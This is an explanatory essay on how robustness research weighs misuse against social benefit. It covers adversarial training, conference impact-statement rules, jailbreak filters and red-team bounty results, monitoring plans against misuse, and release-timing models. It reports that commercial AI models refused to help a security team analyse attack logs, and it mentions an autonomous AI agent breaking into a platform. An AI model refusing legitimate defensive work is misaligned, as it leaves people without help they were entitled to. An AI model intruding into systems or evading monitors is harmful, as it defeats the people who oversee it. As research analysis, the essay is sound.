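# How Authors of Robustness and Reliability Research Weigh Misuse Against Social Benefit

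## Robustness, reliability and what conferences ask authors to write

Robustness research in machine learning is the study of how to keep a model's output correct when its input changes, especially when someone changes the input to fool the model. Reliability research on language models aims for output that is correct, suitably confident and in line with instructions. Researchers in both fields publish mostly at conferences, and since 2020 several of the largest conferences have asked authors to write about how their work may affect society. Engineers who have made a classifier harder to fool, or a chatbot less likely to invent facts, now explain in a paragraph or on a form who may benefit and who may be harmed. Judging these explanations requires some knowledge of the methods and of exactly what the conferences asked for.

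### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2014 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their image classifier labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the classifier labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

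A word can't be changed by a tiny amount such as 0.007, so attacks on text work by substitution. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), Di Jin and colleagues swapped words for near-synonyms until a classifier changed its answer. In one negative film review, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed the classifier's verdict to positive, though any reader would still see the review as negative. With chat assistants, attackers usually alter a prompt, and the error they want is an answer that the developers trained the model to refuse.

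Researchers usually write the attacker's problem as a formula. Take a model with parameters θ, an input x and its correct label y. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some bound ε, that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote a measure of size, which for the panda is the largest change to any single pixel value. The bound is a rough substitute for requiring that a person still see a panda. In text, attackers limit the number of swapped words or use a score for similarity of meaning.

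Changes this small can have a large effect because there are so many of them. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours holds 150,528 numbers. Suppose the score for "panda" were a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights of average size 0.01. Moving each number by 0.007 in the direction that lowers the score would reduce it by 150,528 × 0.007 × 0.01, or about 10.5, although no single change is visible. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them near a given image for the method to work.

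Adversarial training uses the same search for defence. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2017, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The developer picks the parameters that keep the worst-case loss low, averaged over the training data:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

For each batch of images, the training program changes each image in several small steps that each raise the loss, trimming any change that grows past ε. It then adjusts the parameters so that the altered images get their correct labels. With seven steps, training takes roughly eight times as much computation. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Madry's adversarially trained network labelled about 87% of unaltered images correctly, against 95% for an ordinary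 network. Under a strong attack, it still labelled about 46% correctly, while the ordinary network got fewer than 4% right. Accuracy under attack measures adversarial robustness, a model's ability to give the right output on inputs altered to fool it.

Neither formula contains a term for the model's purpose. Training runs the same way whether the label y is "stop sign" or the name of a person on a watch list. The "attacker" is anyone who alters the input, including a vandal with stickers and a demonstrator in face paint.

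### Reliability of language models

The most familiar part of a language model's reliability is factual accuracy, the share of its answers that are true. The model also needs to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that users can decide which answers to check.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 90% confidence on 100 of them and gets 70 right, a gap of 20 percentage points. It gives 60% confidence on the other 100 and gets 60 right, so the gap is zero. The average gap, weighted by the number of questions, is 10 points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error, and lower is better. However, a model can have a low error even when its confidence does not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. This model is right on 130 of 200 questions, or 65%, so its error would fall to zero if it gave 65% confidence every time.

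Reliability also covers how consistently a model follows instructions. A hospital clerk who asks for summaries of patient files without names cannot rely on a model that includes a name in one summary out of twenty, or that follows one phrasing of the request but ignores another. Reliability overlaps with robustness here, because when a user persuades a company's assistant to break its rules, the assistant has failed to follow the company's instructions and the user's prompt is an adversarial example.

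### Misuse and dual use

A method or finding is misused when someone other than its authors uses it for a harmful end. In the plainest case, researchers publish an attack on a fraud filter so that banks can repair the filter, and a thief uses the code to empty accounts. The familiar precautions against this kind of misuse are withholding the code, warning the bank first, and watching for suspicious use.

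A method is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends while working as designed. A face recogniser that still works when people wear scarves, heavy make-up or patterned glasses can find a missing child in a railway station. A repressive state can use the same software to find dissidents, without stealing, breaking or diverting anything. The harm falls on the subject, the person whom the system observes or judges, while the benefit goes to the operator, who runs it. Withholding the code from outsiders does little to prevent this harm if the developer sells the software to the state.

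Not all conference organisers use "dual use" in this narrow sense. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, uses the term as a heading for benefits or harms that arise when technology works correctly, when it gives wrong results, and when it is misused. An author submitting to an ACL conference can therefore discuss "dual use" by writing only about errors. The narrow sense is more useful for research that aims to remove errors, because most of the harm that remains comes from technology that works correctly.

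### The rules from 2020 to now

In 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) introduced the first general requirement for authors to discuss the consequences of their work for society. Brent Hecht and other computer scientists had earlier proposed that peer review should consider the likely consequences of research, both good and bad. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) record in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that every submission had to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, covering "both positive and negative outcomes". This statement, which did not count towards the page limit, was the first version of what is now usually called an impact statement.

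The organisers were less clear about what would happen to a bad statement. They said in their FAQ that no paper could be rejected solely because of its statement, but in the call for papers they said that a paper might be rejected on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that these two positions are hard to reconcile. According to guidance quoted in *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), authors could write that the discussion did not apply to them if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". Authors did this in about a tenth of accepted papers. The word "general" matters for robustness research because a defence that works on any classifier is highly general.

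The requirement for a separate statement lasted one year. The next program chairs announced its replacement, a checklist, in a blog post, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. They had read a survey of authors and concluded that people wanted more guidance and more freedom in where to put the discussion. The checklist put societal impact alongside reproducibility and limitations, and authors could answer "no" without risking rejection. Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Ashurst and colleagues report that NeurIPS now asked only whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts, whereas the 2020 statement had to cover good outcomes as well.

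NeurIPS has since widened the question again. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) ends with a recent version of the checklist, whose tenth question covers potential positive and negative societal impacts. Authors answer yes, no or "N/A" and briefly justify the answer. The checklist remains compulsory. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its main-track handbook that they don't need a section called "broader impacts" but should still consider possible harms, which they may discuss anywhere in the paper within the page limit.

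Other large conferences have different rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still uses the 2020 NeurIPS rule, almost word for word. For its 2026 meeting, it required a separate impact statement on ethical aspects and future societal consequences, outside the page limit. It also supplied a stock text for authors who saw nothing out of the ordinary, in which they declare that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers mildly warned that if somebody later flags the paper for ethics review, everyone will see that the authors used the stock text.

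An ethics statement is optional at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). For its 2027 meeting, whose papers were due in September 2026, ICLR recommends a statement of up to one page if authors think their submission raises questions under its code of ethics. All authors must read and acknowledge the code, and they must also provide a statement on the use of AI in preparing the paper.

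The ACL conferences combine the two approaches. Under its current call for papers, ACL Rolling Review requires a checklist and a limitations section, while an ethics section is optional. It rejects papers without a limitations section before review, and authors who give misleading checklist answers also risk rejection. Since the 2025 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, the checklist answers for accepted papers have been public, a change ACL Rolling Review describes in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*.

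Conferences also have codes of ethics, which cover more than the forms do. NeurIPS refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems" and strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people privacy, free speech or liberty. The ban is narrow because it depends on the primary goal, so a team that teaches a detector to see through camouflage could pass by naming robustness as its goal, regardless of who buys the detector. Far more work falls under the discouragement, since almost any good recogniser could help someone deny another person's liberty. When a paper exposes a security flaw, NeurIPS expects its authors to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. That usually means coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers tell the system's maker about the flaw before they publish it.

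Reviewers enforce the codes through the ethics flag, a formal mark that a submission raises an ethical concern. At ICML, a flagged paper goes to ethics reviewers, who can comment on it but cannot reject it. The program chairs can reject it in extreme cases. NeurIPS reserves the right to revoke a paper's publication status. ACL Rolling Review is stricter about the written discussion and may reject a paper that does not adequately address a legitimate concern.

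### Between a direct path and a generic method

Conferences need a way to decide which papers should discuss harm, so that theorists don't all have to write a page of speculation. NeurIPS asks whether the research has "a direct path to any negative applications", and gives two examples. A paper that improves the quality of image generators may properly point out that people could use the improvement to make deepfakes for disinformation, but a paper on a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not point out that it would let people train deepfake models faster.

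This makes sense because a better image generator can directly produce something harmful, such as a fake photograph. A faster optimiser speeds up the training of deepfake models, tumour detectors and spelling correctors alike, so its authors have nothing specific to report about any of them. The same wording appears in the checklist that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) attached to *iPad*, a paper on self-driving, so authors have worked under it for at least two years.

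Adversarial training resembles the optimiser in that it can be used to train any kind of classifier, and researchers commonly test it on small photographs of frogs and lorries. An author who answers "N/A" on that basis is following the guidance as written. But faster training helps every user of neural networks in about the same way, whereas robustness most helps operators whose systems people are trying to fool. Those people include both fraudsters and people trying to evade surveillance. If the same author tests the same algorithm on faces, or on pedestrians filmed from a drone, the path to a harmful application becomes short, even though only the test data has changed. A rule that sorts papers by their distance from an application will therefore sort robustness papers largely by their choice of benchmark.

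The NeurIPS guidance also gives researchers who build defences two pieces of advice that point in different directions. NeurIPS lists "providing defenses in addition to attacks" among the ways to mitigate harm. ACL Rolling Review repeats the phrase and gives adversarial attacks as an example of a security risk. Researchers who have built a defence can easily conclude that their contribution is itself the mitigation and that nothing remains to discuss. Yet NeurIPS also asks authors to consider harms that arise when a technology is "being used as intended and functioning correctly", which describes the robust face recogniser used by a repressive state. Both pieces of advice appear in the same short list, with no guidance on which should prevail for a defence.

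ICML's *Research Ethics* sets a different limit. Authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods or applications, but need not deal comprehensively with general-purpose methods that others apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". That exemption is harder for a robustness researcher to claim. Police forces already use face recognition, so it is foreseeable that they would want a version that disguises do not defeat. ICML also reminds authors that the EU's AI Act bans most real-time biometric identification by police in public places, and makes them responsible for complying with the Act where it applies. However, ICML accepts the stock text when the impacts are "well established" ones for machine learning, and an author could argue that surveillance is now one of them.

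Reliability research has the same difficulty in a milder form. Dening and colleagues compared ten methods of survival analysis, the statistical prediction of the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure, on 49 datasets. They found that developers of complex models can get much better calibrated predictions, while ranking people by risk almost as well, if they choose the model's settings by a different score. On broader impacts they answered "N/A", because the study had no obvious or direct links to potential harms. That answer is defensible under the NeurIPS wording, since a benchmark is highly foundational research. But it leaves out the good that well-calibrated survival estimates could do in a clinic, and the possibility that an insurer might use them to turn away sick applicants.

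Guo and colleagues had a definite application and answered "yes" to the question about positive and negative impacts. They justified the answer by saying that the introduction summarises the paper's application to autonomous driving and traffic safety, but they named no negative impacts in the justification.

The ICLR and ACL texts come closer to addressing the problem. ICLR warns in its code that well-intended actions may lead to harm even when they "accomplish desired outcomes", and says that when the interests of groups conflict, the needs of the less advantaged deserve priority. ACL Rolling Review drops the word "direct" and encourages discussion wherever authors see a path to any application, positive or negative. It also asks whether the research could benefit some stakeholders while harming others. An author answering that question about a robust face recogniser would have to mention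 the person in front of the camera as well as the person who bought it, even if the paper's experiments used only images of animals and vehicles.

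## Arguments over who benefits when an AI system is harder to fool

A face recogniser receives much the same image from a masked protester as from a masked bank robber. Security researchers call both attackers, and a defence that makes the recogniser work despite masks will identify both. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) presents a political critique of robustness research based on this point. Its four authors, from Harvard, the Citizen Lab in Toronto and Microsoft, argue that anyone who secures a machine learning system also affects, intentionally or not, what its subjects can do about it.

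Subjects often have few other options. They rarely have a say in whether the police or a landlord installs the system, and opting out can mean handing over more personal information. When the paper appeared, Clearview AI, a company that collects face photographs from the public internet, required people who wanted to opt out to send it a picture of their government identification.

The premise is true of a single camera but less clearly true of a whole market, because a bank and a riot squad run separate systems, and a vendor could sell the hardened version only to the bank. Academic researchers can't choose in this way, because any method they publish is available to both.

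### Attacks that can help subjects

Albert and colleagues describe three kinds of attack that subjects, or people acting for them, could put to good use. One is membership inference, in which someone queries a model to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. This works because models tend to give more confident outputs for examples they trained on. A woman who suspects that a company trained its face recogniser on her photographs could use the attack to find out whether she has grounds to sue. If the company hardens the model against membership inference, she loses that evidence. Albert and colleagues mainly discuss this kind of loss, but the defence also protects subjects. Anyone who could test whether a named patient's record was in the training data of an HIV clinic's model would learn something the patient is entitled to keep private.

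Adversarial examples are a clearer case. A photographer who documents a protest may want to post the pictures without helping the police identify the people in them. The EqualAIs project built software that alters an image so that a face detector is less likely to find faces in it. An adversarial technique that subjects use in this way is a protective attack. Experiments are needed to show how well such tools work, but where they do work, a more robust detector removes that protection.

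The remaining attack is model inversion, which means working back from a model's outputs to private features of its training data. Albert and colleagues also use the term for copying a model through repeated queries, which other researchers usually call model extraction. In their example, which depends on this copying, a lender scores applicants with a model that outsiders are not allowed to inspect. An auditor with a copy could check whether race or gender changes the score. Albert and colleagues say this may be one of the only ways to find out, but that seems too strong, since an auditor could also submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender.

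### An arms race between protesters and a state

Albert and colleagues also worry about what happens over several rounds of attack and defence. They imagine the following sequence:

1. A state uses face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest, and the protesters put on masks.
2. The state adopts methods that recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing designed to fool the recogniser.
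3. The state hardens its system against the clothing, using a toolkit released by the Chinese technology company Baidu. The protesters put on 3D-printed adversarial glasses.
4. The state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

They cite published research for nearly every technique on the list. They invented the sequence itself, and they admit that it may seem far-fetched.

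The last step supports their conclusion less well than the earlier ones. The state turns to irises and gait because the glasses worked, so it would have had no reason to switch if the defence in the third round had been stronger. The protesters lose either way, because the state can identify them by their faces if the defence succeeds and has a reason to watch them by other means if it fails. The second and third rounds are more troubling for researchers, because in both the state gets what it needs from public work whose authors need not have intended any harm.

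Albert and colleagues look for remedies in the commercial spyware industry, where governments have bought surveillance software and used it against activists. They want vendors to apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, turn away customers with poor human rights records, and refuse to harden a client's system against protesters. They also want products to log how people use and attack them and to shut down when they detect misuse, and they want engineers to ask where the systems they secure will end up.

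The authors concede that these remedies are imperfect and that voluntary practices have done little to stop systematic abuse of spyware. Another problem is that most of the remedies bind vendors, who have contracts and customer lists, while a university group that posts its code online has neither. A log of attempted attacks on a face recogniser also records who tried to evade it, so if the operator keeps the log, the safeguard could help a repressive state find the people it should protect.

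### Where operator and subject want the same thing

Much of the public benefit that people expect from robustness comes from systems whose operators and subjects want the same result, so dissidents have no need to fool them. If a vandal puts stickers on a stop sign and a self-driving car fails to recognise it, the passengers, the people on the crossing and the manufacturer all lose. Patients and hospitals both want a scan to lead to a correct diagnosis.

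One objection to making AI systems harder to fool is that attacks may be too rare to justify the cost of defending against them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most real-world applications have no immediate need for robust models. For example, they say that an attacker with enough access to alter a medical image undetected, turning a benign diagnosis into cancer or the reverse, could more easily change the patient's record.

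They also compare the costs in a simple model. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then break even when

p × A = z

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

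The CIFAR-10 results from Madry and colleagues fall well short of that. Their adversarially trained network lost 8 points on unaltered images. Put the ordinary network's accuracies (unaltered and under attack) on the left and the robust network's on the right, and the two make equally many errors when

0.95(1 − p) + 0.04p = 0.87(1 − p) + 0.46p

which gives p = 0.16. Someone would have to attack about one image in six before the robust network made fewer mistakes overall. The figures come from tiny photographs and a 2017 method, so they can't settle anything about a real car, but they show how a defence can cause more errors than it prevents when attacks are rare.

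This result can reverse when errors caused by attackers do more damage than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues note that a lender can often recover money from an ordinary borrower who should not have had the loan, but not from a fraudster who has moved it to an uncooperative country. The argument is probably weaker for cars, since a collision does about the same damage whether a vandal or bad weather caused the error. Raff and colleagues find robustness most worthwhile after a data theft, or when attackers can study a copy of the model at leisure, as they can with anti-virus software sold to home users. However, their calculation counts only the operator's losses and omits the harm to others, such as a protester who loses the means to hide.

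### Filters against dangerous requests

Developers of language models have a stronger case. A chat assistant that explains how to make a nerve agent endangers people who have never used the assistant, and many users deliberately try to get past its refusals. Developers therefore add filters, classifiers that check requests and answers. An adversarial prompt that gets past a filter is often called a jailbreak.

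Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two rounds of results. The first, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), describes a bounty offered to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. The team's later, improved filters still needed 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

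Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both refusals and computation. Their filter evaluates each answer together with the request that produced it. In red-team tests, attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. To save computation, the team added a first check that uses the model's internal activations and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. When they tested the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. That would mean 500 refusals per million exchanges, compared with 3,800 for the improved 2025 filters.

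More than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. An earlier version, which used a small separate language model for the first check, had also survived the bounty programme, but experts outside the programme broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort. Surviving a bounty programme therefore shows that a system is hard to break, but doesn't rule out a successful attack.

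Restrictions meant to stop attackers from misusing AI models can also hinder defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, responded in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into it. The company's security team wanted AI help reviewing more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. The commercial models they tried first refused because the evidence contained real attack commands and malicious code, so the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that restrictive models slow down incident responders while attackers work without such limits. Cisco sells security services, so he has an interest in the question, but the Hugging Face case supports him.

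This complaint can be valid even when the average refusal rate is low. If a filter refuses 0.05% of all traffic, nearly all of those refusals could fall on the few professionals who handle dangerous material every day.

### How robust the filters need to be

Some safety researchers think developers can control misuse with filters that remain easy to fool. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* describes a plan that requires no more robustness than GPT-4 or Claude 2 had. The developer removes most biology from the main model's training data and offers a separate biology model to customers who have shown a passport. Several different classifiers monitor the traffic, and human experts read the most suspicious exchanges. The developer bans anyone caught misusing the models and reports them to the FBI.

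The plan works, if it does, because a would-be bioterrorist probably needs a lot of help. Suppose that a plot takes 100 queries and the monitors catch each one with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching the plotter at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

The chance of catching a plotter depends heavily on how many queries the plot needs. If ten good answers were enough, the chance would fall to 40%. The formula also assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught. But a plotter who finds one phrasing that fools every monitor can use it 100 times, and Redwood Research accepts that its plan would fail in that case. It hopes to prevent this by banning people before they can experiment. With 200 plotters, about one would probably get through, so Redwood Research suggests tightening the checks or closing the service once more than three investigations are open.

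Redwood Research grants that better robustness "would still help considerably", so the disagreement is about whether it is necessary. That depends on how many queries a plot needs, whether attackers can practise without being detected, and whether developers can identify their customers. Redwood's plan also does nothing about models that people download and run themselves.

Raff and colleagues recommend credit-card registration, customer checks and audits as alternatives to robust models. Such alternatives burden ordinary users too, who must identify themselves and may have strangers read what they write. A critic who worries about surveillance might reasonably prefer a robust filter that doesn't record users' names.

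### A toy calculation

The arguments so far concern different people, and simple invented numbers help to show how their interests add up. Suppose a face recogniser is fooled by 60% of attempts to evade it, and a new defence lowers that to 20%. Criminals make 1,000 attempts, each worth 10 units of harm if it succeeds. Dissidents make 300 attempts, each worth 50 units of benefit if it succeeds. The defence stops 40% of all attempts that are made, so its net effect is

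0.4 × (1,000 × 10 − 300 × 50) = 0.4 × (10,000 − 15,000) = −2,000

With fewer dissidents, the same defence does good:

| Dissident attempts | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | 2,000 | +2,000 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 300 | 4,000 | 6,000 | −2,000 |

A robustness paper might report that a defence cuts the success rate of attacks from 60% to 20%. That reduction increases the harm from a bad deployment in the same proportion as the benefit from a good one. Whether the defence helps or harms depends on who tries to fool the system and what is at stake for them, and the paper measures neither.

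The example assumes that the defence stops everyone equally well, but criminals may have more money to develop new attacks. If the defence lowered their success rate only from 60% to 50%, while the dissidents' rate still fell to 20%, it would prevent 1,000 units of harm. Even with only 100 dissident attempts, it would also eliminate 2,000 units of benefit, making the net effect negative. The opposite could happen if dissidents had better technical help than criminals.

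Authors who want to show that their work does more good than harm therefore have to estimate both or explain why they don't need to. Four common justifications are of the second kind.

### "A defence cannot be misused"

Defences against adversarial attacks add little to the danger of break-ins and fraud. A thief can't use an adversarially trained image classifier to empty a bank account, for example. This is presumably why NeurIPS lists defences among the ways to mitigate harm.

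But the claim leaves out dissidents, who may benefit from being able to fool an AI system. In 2019, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a programme to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues ask who would be deceiving it. The same question applies to misuse filters. Anthropic's developers train their classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules, which they call a constitution. A government that wanted chatbots to refuse questions about a massacre could use the same method with a different constitution.

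Attack and defence are also hard to separate in practice. The Baidu toolkit that hardens the state's recogniser in the arms race is titled a toolbox for generating adversarial examples, because adversarial training needs attacks to train on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a broader concern, that AI capabilities developed for defence may also speed up offence. It cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report expects researchers to weigh whether defensive work brings a net gain in security.

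### "The method is too general to judge"

A general method's social effect is the sum of its effects in every deployment. The NeurIPS exemption for generic algorithms has a fair basis, since their authors cannot know who will use them, but not knowing the total effect doesn't show that it is zero.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, suggest judging a family of methods rather than a single paper. By that standard, researchers can't excuse their work by saying, even truthfully, that their own paper changes little. One paper that raises accuracy under attack by two points has almost no effect on the world, but fifty such papers may together produce a recogniser that a scarf no longer defeats.

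The suggestion also calls for work that no single author can do. Adversarial training methods serve carmakers, banks and surveillance agencies, and comparing these uses would require deployment data that a machine learning group does not have. Individual authors could still say which kinds of system people most often try to fool and who those people are, which would take two sentences in a paper on face recognition.

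### "Attackers would find it anyway"

Publishing a finding does little extra harm if the people who would abuse it will soon have it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this as one factor among several, but only when the discovery would happen outside the scientific community. They reject the argument that some other researcher would publish it, because every research group could use that excuse and a shared policy could restrain them all.

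Commey gives the argument a precise form for developers deciding whether to release the weights of a powerful model. Each group that lacks the model finds an adequate substitute at some constant rate λ per year. After t years, the chance that it still has none is e^(−λt). If the model has usefulness q to the group, release therefore adds an expected

q × e^(−λt)

to what the group would have had anyway.

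In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ, the rate at which a group finds a substitute for the model, is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so release helps the defenders more if both groups find the model equally useful. If the rates are instead 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release helps the adversaries 3.7 times as much. Casual wrongdoers gain nearly the full value of the model in either case because they have almost no other source. The argument that wrongdoers would find a substitute anyway may therefore be true of an intelligence service but not of a teenager.

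In robustness research, the potential misuser is the system's operator rather than its attacker. A large surveillance state has engineers who could develop a defence themselves, so withholding the method would hardly slow it. Withholding would mostly hold back smaller operators, such as schools, landlords and small police forces, which probably could not develop the method themselves. Some of them would use it to protect people and others to watch them. The argument that withholding makes little difference is therefore strongest for the most powerful abusers. But it gives authors no reason to leave those abusers out of an impact statement, since they can describe a harm and still publish the work.

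### "Publication helps defenders more"

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about how to disclose flaws. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes two main camps. Supporters of full disclosure publish flaws openly to force vendors to act, while supporters of coordinated disclosure prefer to warn vendors privately first. Both camps expect publication to lead to a repair. The paper also identifies the unequal resources of attackers and defenders as an inherent problem of dual-use research, and this inequality makes a repair less certain.

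Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers took their optimism about disclosure from software security. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defence, because the vendor can write a patch and users can install it. Social systems are harder to patch. If researchers publish a better way to imitate voices, nobody can send out an update that stops people being fooled over the phone. Attacks on image classifiers fall between these two cases. Developers can retrain the model, but the CIFAR-10 results show that this lowers accuracy and still leaves many attacks working.

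Two models from July 2026 cover release decisions in more detail. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer that chooses when a new AI model reaches software defenders and when it reaches their adversaries. The defenders must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. The adversaries only have to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and write an exploit.

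Because of this difference, giving both sides better models helps the defenders very little. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defenders' welfare, measured in units of damage, rises only from −13.79 to −13.22. If the defenders have the newer model and the adversary stays one generation behind, welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. In the main case, with two flaws to fix, the best head start for defenders is 24 weeks.

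There is some precedent for giving defenders a head start. Mozilla reportedly used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before Anthropic released it publicly. The inputs to Landolt and colleagues' model are much less certain. They obtained the success rates for each step by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. They also assume that the adversary cannot obtain the new AI model, or an equivalent, during the head start.

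Commey drops this last assumption and finds that a head start can then give defenders almost no advantage. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of 0.5 per year while adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 per year, a one-year head start gives the defenders only an 11% chance of being ready first. Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Controlled access, for example, came out best in 7.7% of cases in a narrow range and 32.3% in a wide one. Commey lists six quantities that someone would have to measure before the model could guide a real decision, including how quickly each side finds substitutes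 and how often safeguards block legitimate defenders.

An author who writes that publication favours defenders is thus making an empirical claim about speeds and resources, usually without data on either. The author also assumes that the defender deserves to win. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only effects on security, and Landolt and colleagues define the adversary as someone who causes damage. If the defender were a surveillance agency and the adversaries were dissidents, the same equations would imply that the agency should get a head start.

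## Counts of what authors say about harm and benefit

Several research teams have read published papers and counted how often authors name a harm, mention misuse or assume that a more robust system is a better one. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) has the most detailed count for robustness research, covering the impact statements of 91 NeurIPS 2020 papers on attacks and defences. Two of its four authors, Kendra Albert and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, had also worked on the 2020 critique that described a hypothetical arms race between protesters and a state.

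### Adversarial papers at NeurIPS 2020

The team began with the titles of the accepted papers, of which there were about 1,900. They kept titles containing "adversar", "robust", "poison", "steal" or "attack", and dropped those with "generative adversarial", which refers to a way of training generators by making two networks compete. That left 154 papers. They checked these by hand and kept 91 in which an adversary tries to interfere with how a model works. They excluded attacks on the privacy of training data, such as membership inference.

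The 91 papers are close to a full census of one conference, so sampling error is hardly a concern. But the title search also found papers that have little to do with security. Some are on robust statistics, for example estimating the mean of heavy-tailed data, where the "adversary" usually represents the worst errors a dataset might contain. Researchers writing such papers have little reason to discuss thieves or protesters, so including their statements may lower the counts of harm.

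The four authors then coded the statements by answering a fixed list of questions about each one. They based the list on recurring themes they found when reading most of the 16 "spotlight" papers, which had received high review scores. All four first coded the spotlight papers independently and reworded unclear questions. They then randomly assigned each of the other 75 papers to two of the four. Coders discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They dropped a question about whether the statement assumes that technology is neutral, because they could not judge it reliably. They don't report how often they agreed before the discussions, so readers can't tell how difficult the other questions were to judge.

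Two of the questions concern values. Robustness as a final value is the assumption that making any AI system robust is good, whatever the system is used for. The coders also asked whether a statement casts attackers as bad and defenders as good, for instance by describing everyone who uses an attack as "malicious". Three of the 91 papers had no real statement, only a remark that the work was theoretical or had no foreseeable consequences. For the other 88 the results were:

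| Does the statement ... | Yes | No | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| mainly restate conclusions or future work? | 58 | 30 | 0 |
| name any negative impact? | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| name a security harm? | 23 | 65 | 0 |
| name a harm to society outside security? | 13 | 75 | 0 |
| give a specific application? | 36 | 52 | 0 |
| treat robustness as a final value? | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| cast attackers as bad and defenders as good? | 38 | 8 | 42 |

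Among security harms, authors most often mentioned that someone might use the published attack. Thirteen statements referred to harms of a whole field, such as computer vision, and five to the environmental impact of computation. Only five discussed the ethics of conducting the research.

The applications that authors named were mostly self-driving cars and healthcare, where few people have a good reason to fool the system.

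### How far to trust the coding

Coders answered "not applicable" when they could not tell from the text whether an author held the assumption, and excluding these answers changes the results a lot. Of all 88 statements, 70% treated robustness as a final value. Without the 15 unclear ones, the share is 62 of 73, or 85%. For the assumption about attackers and defenders, the share rises from 43% to 83% when the 42 statements that took no position are excluded.

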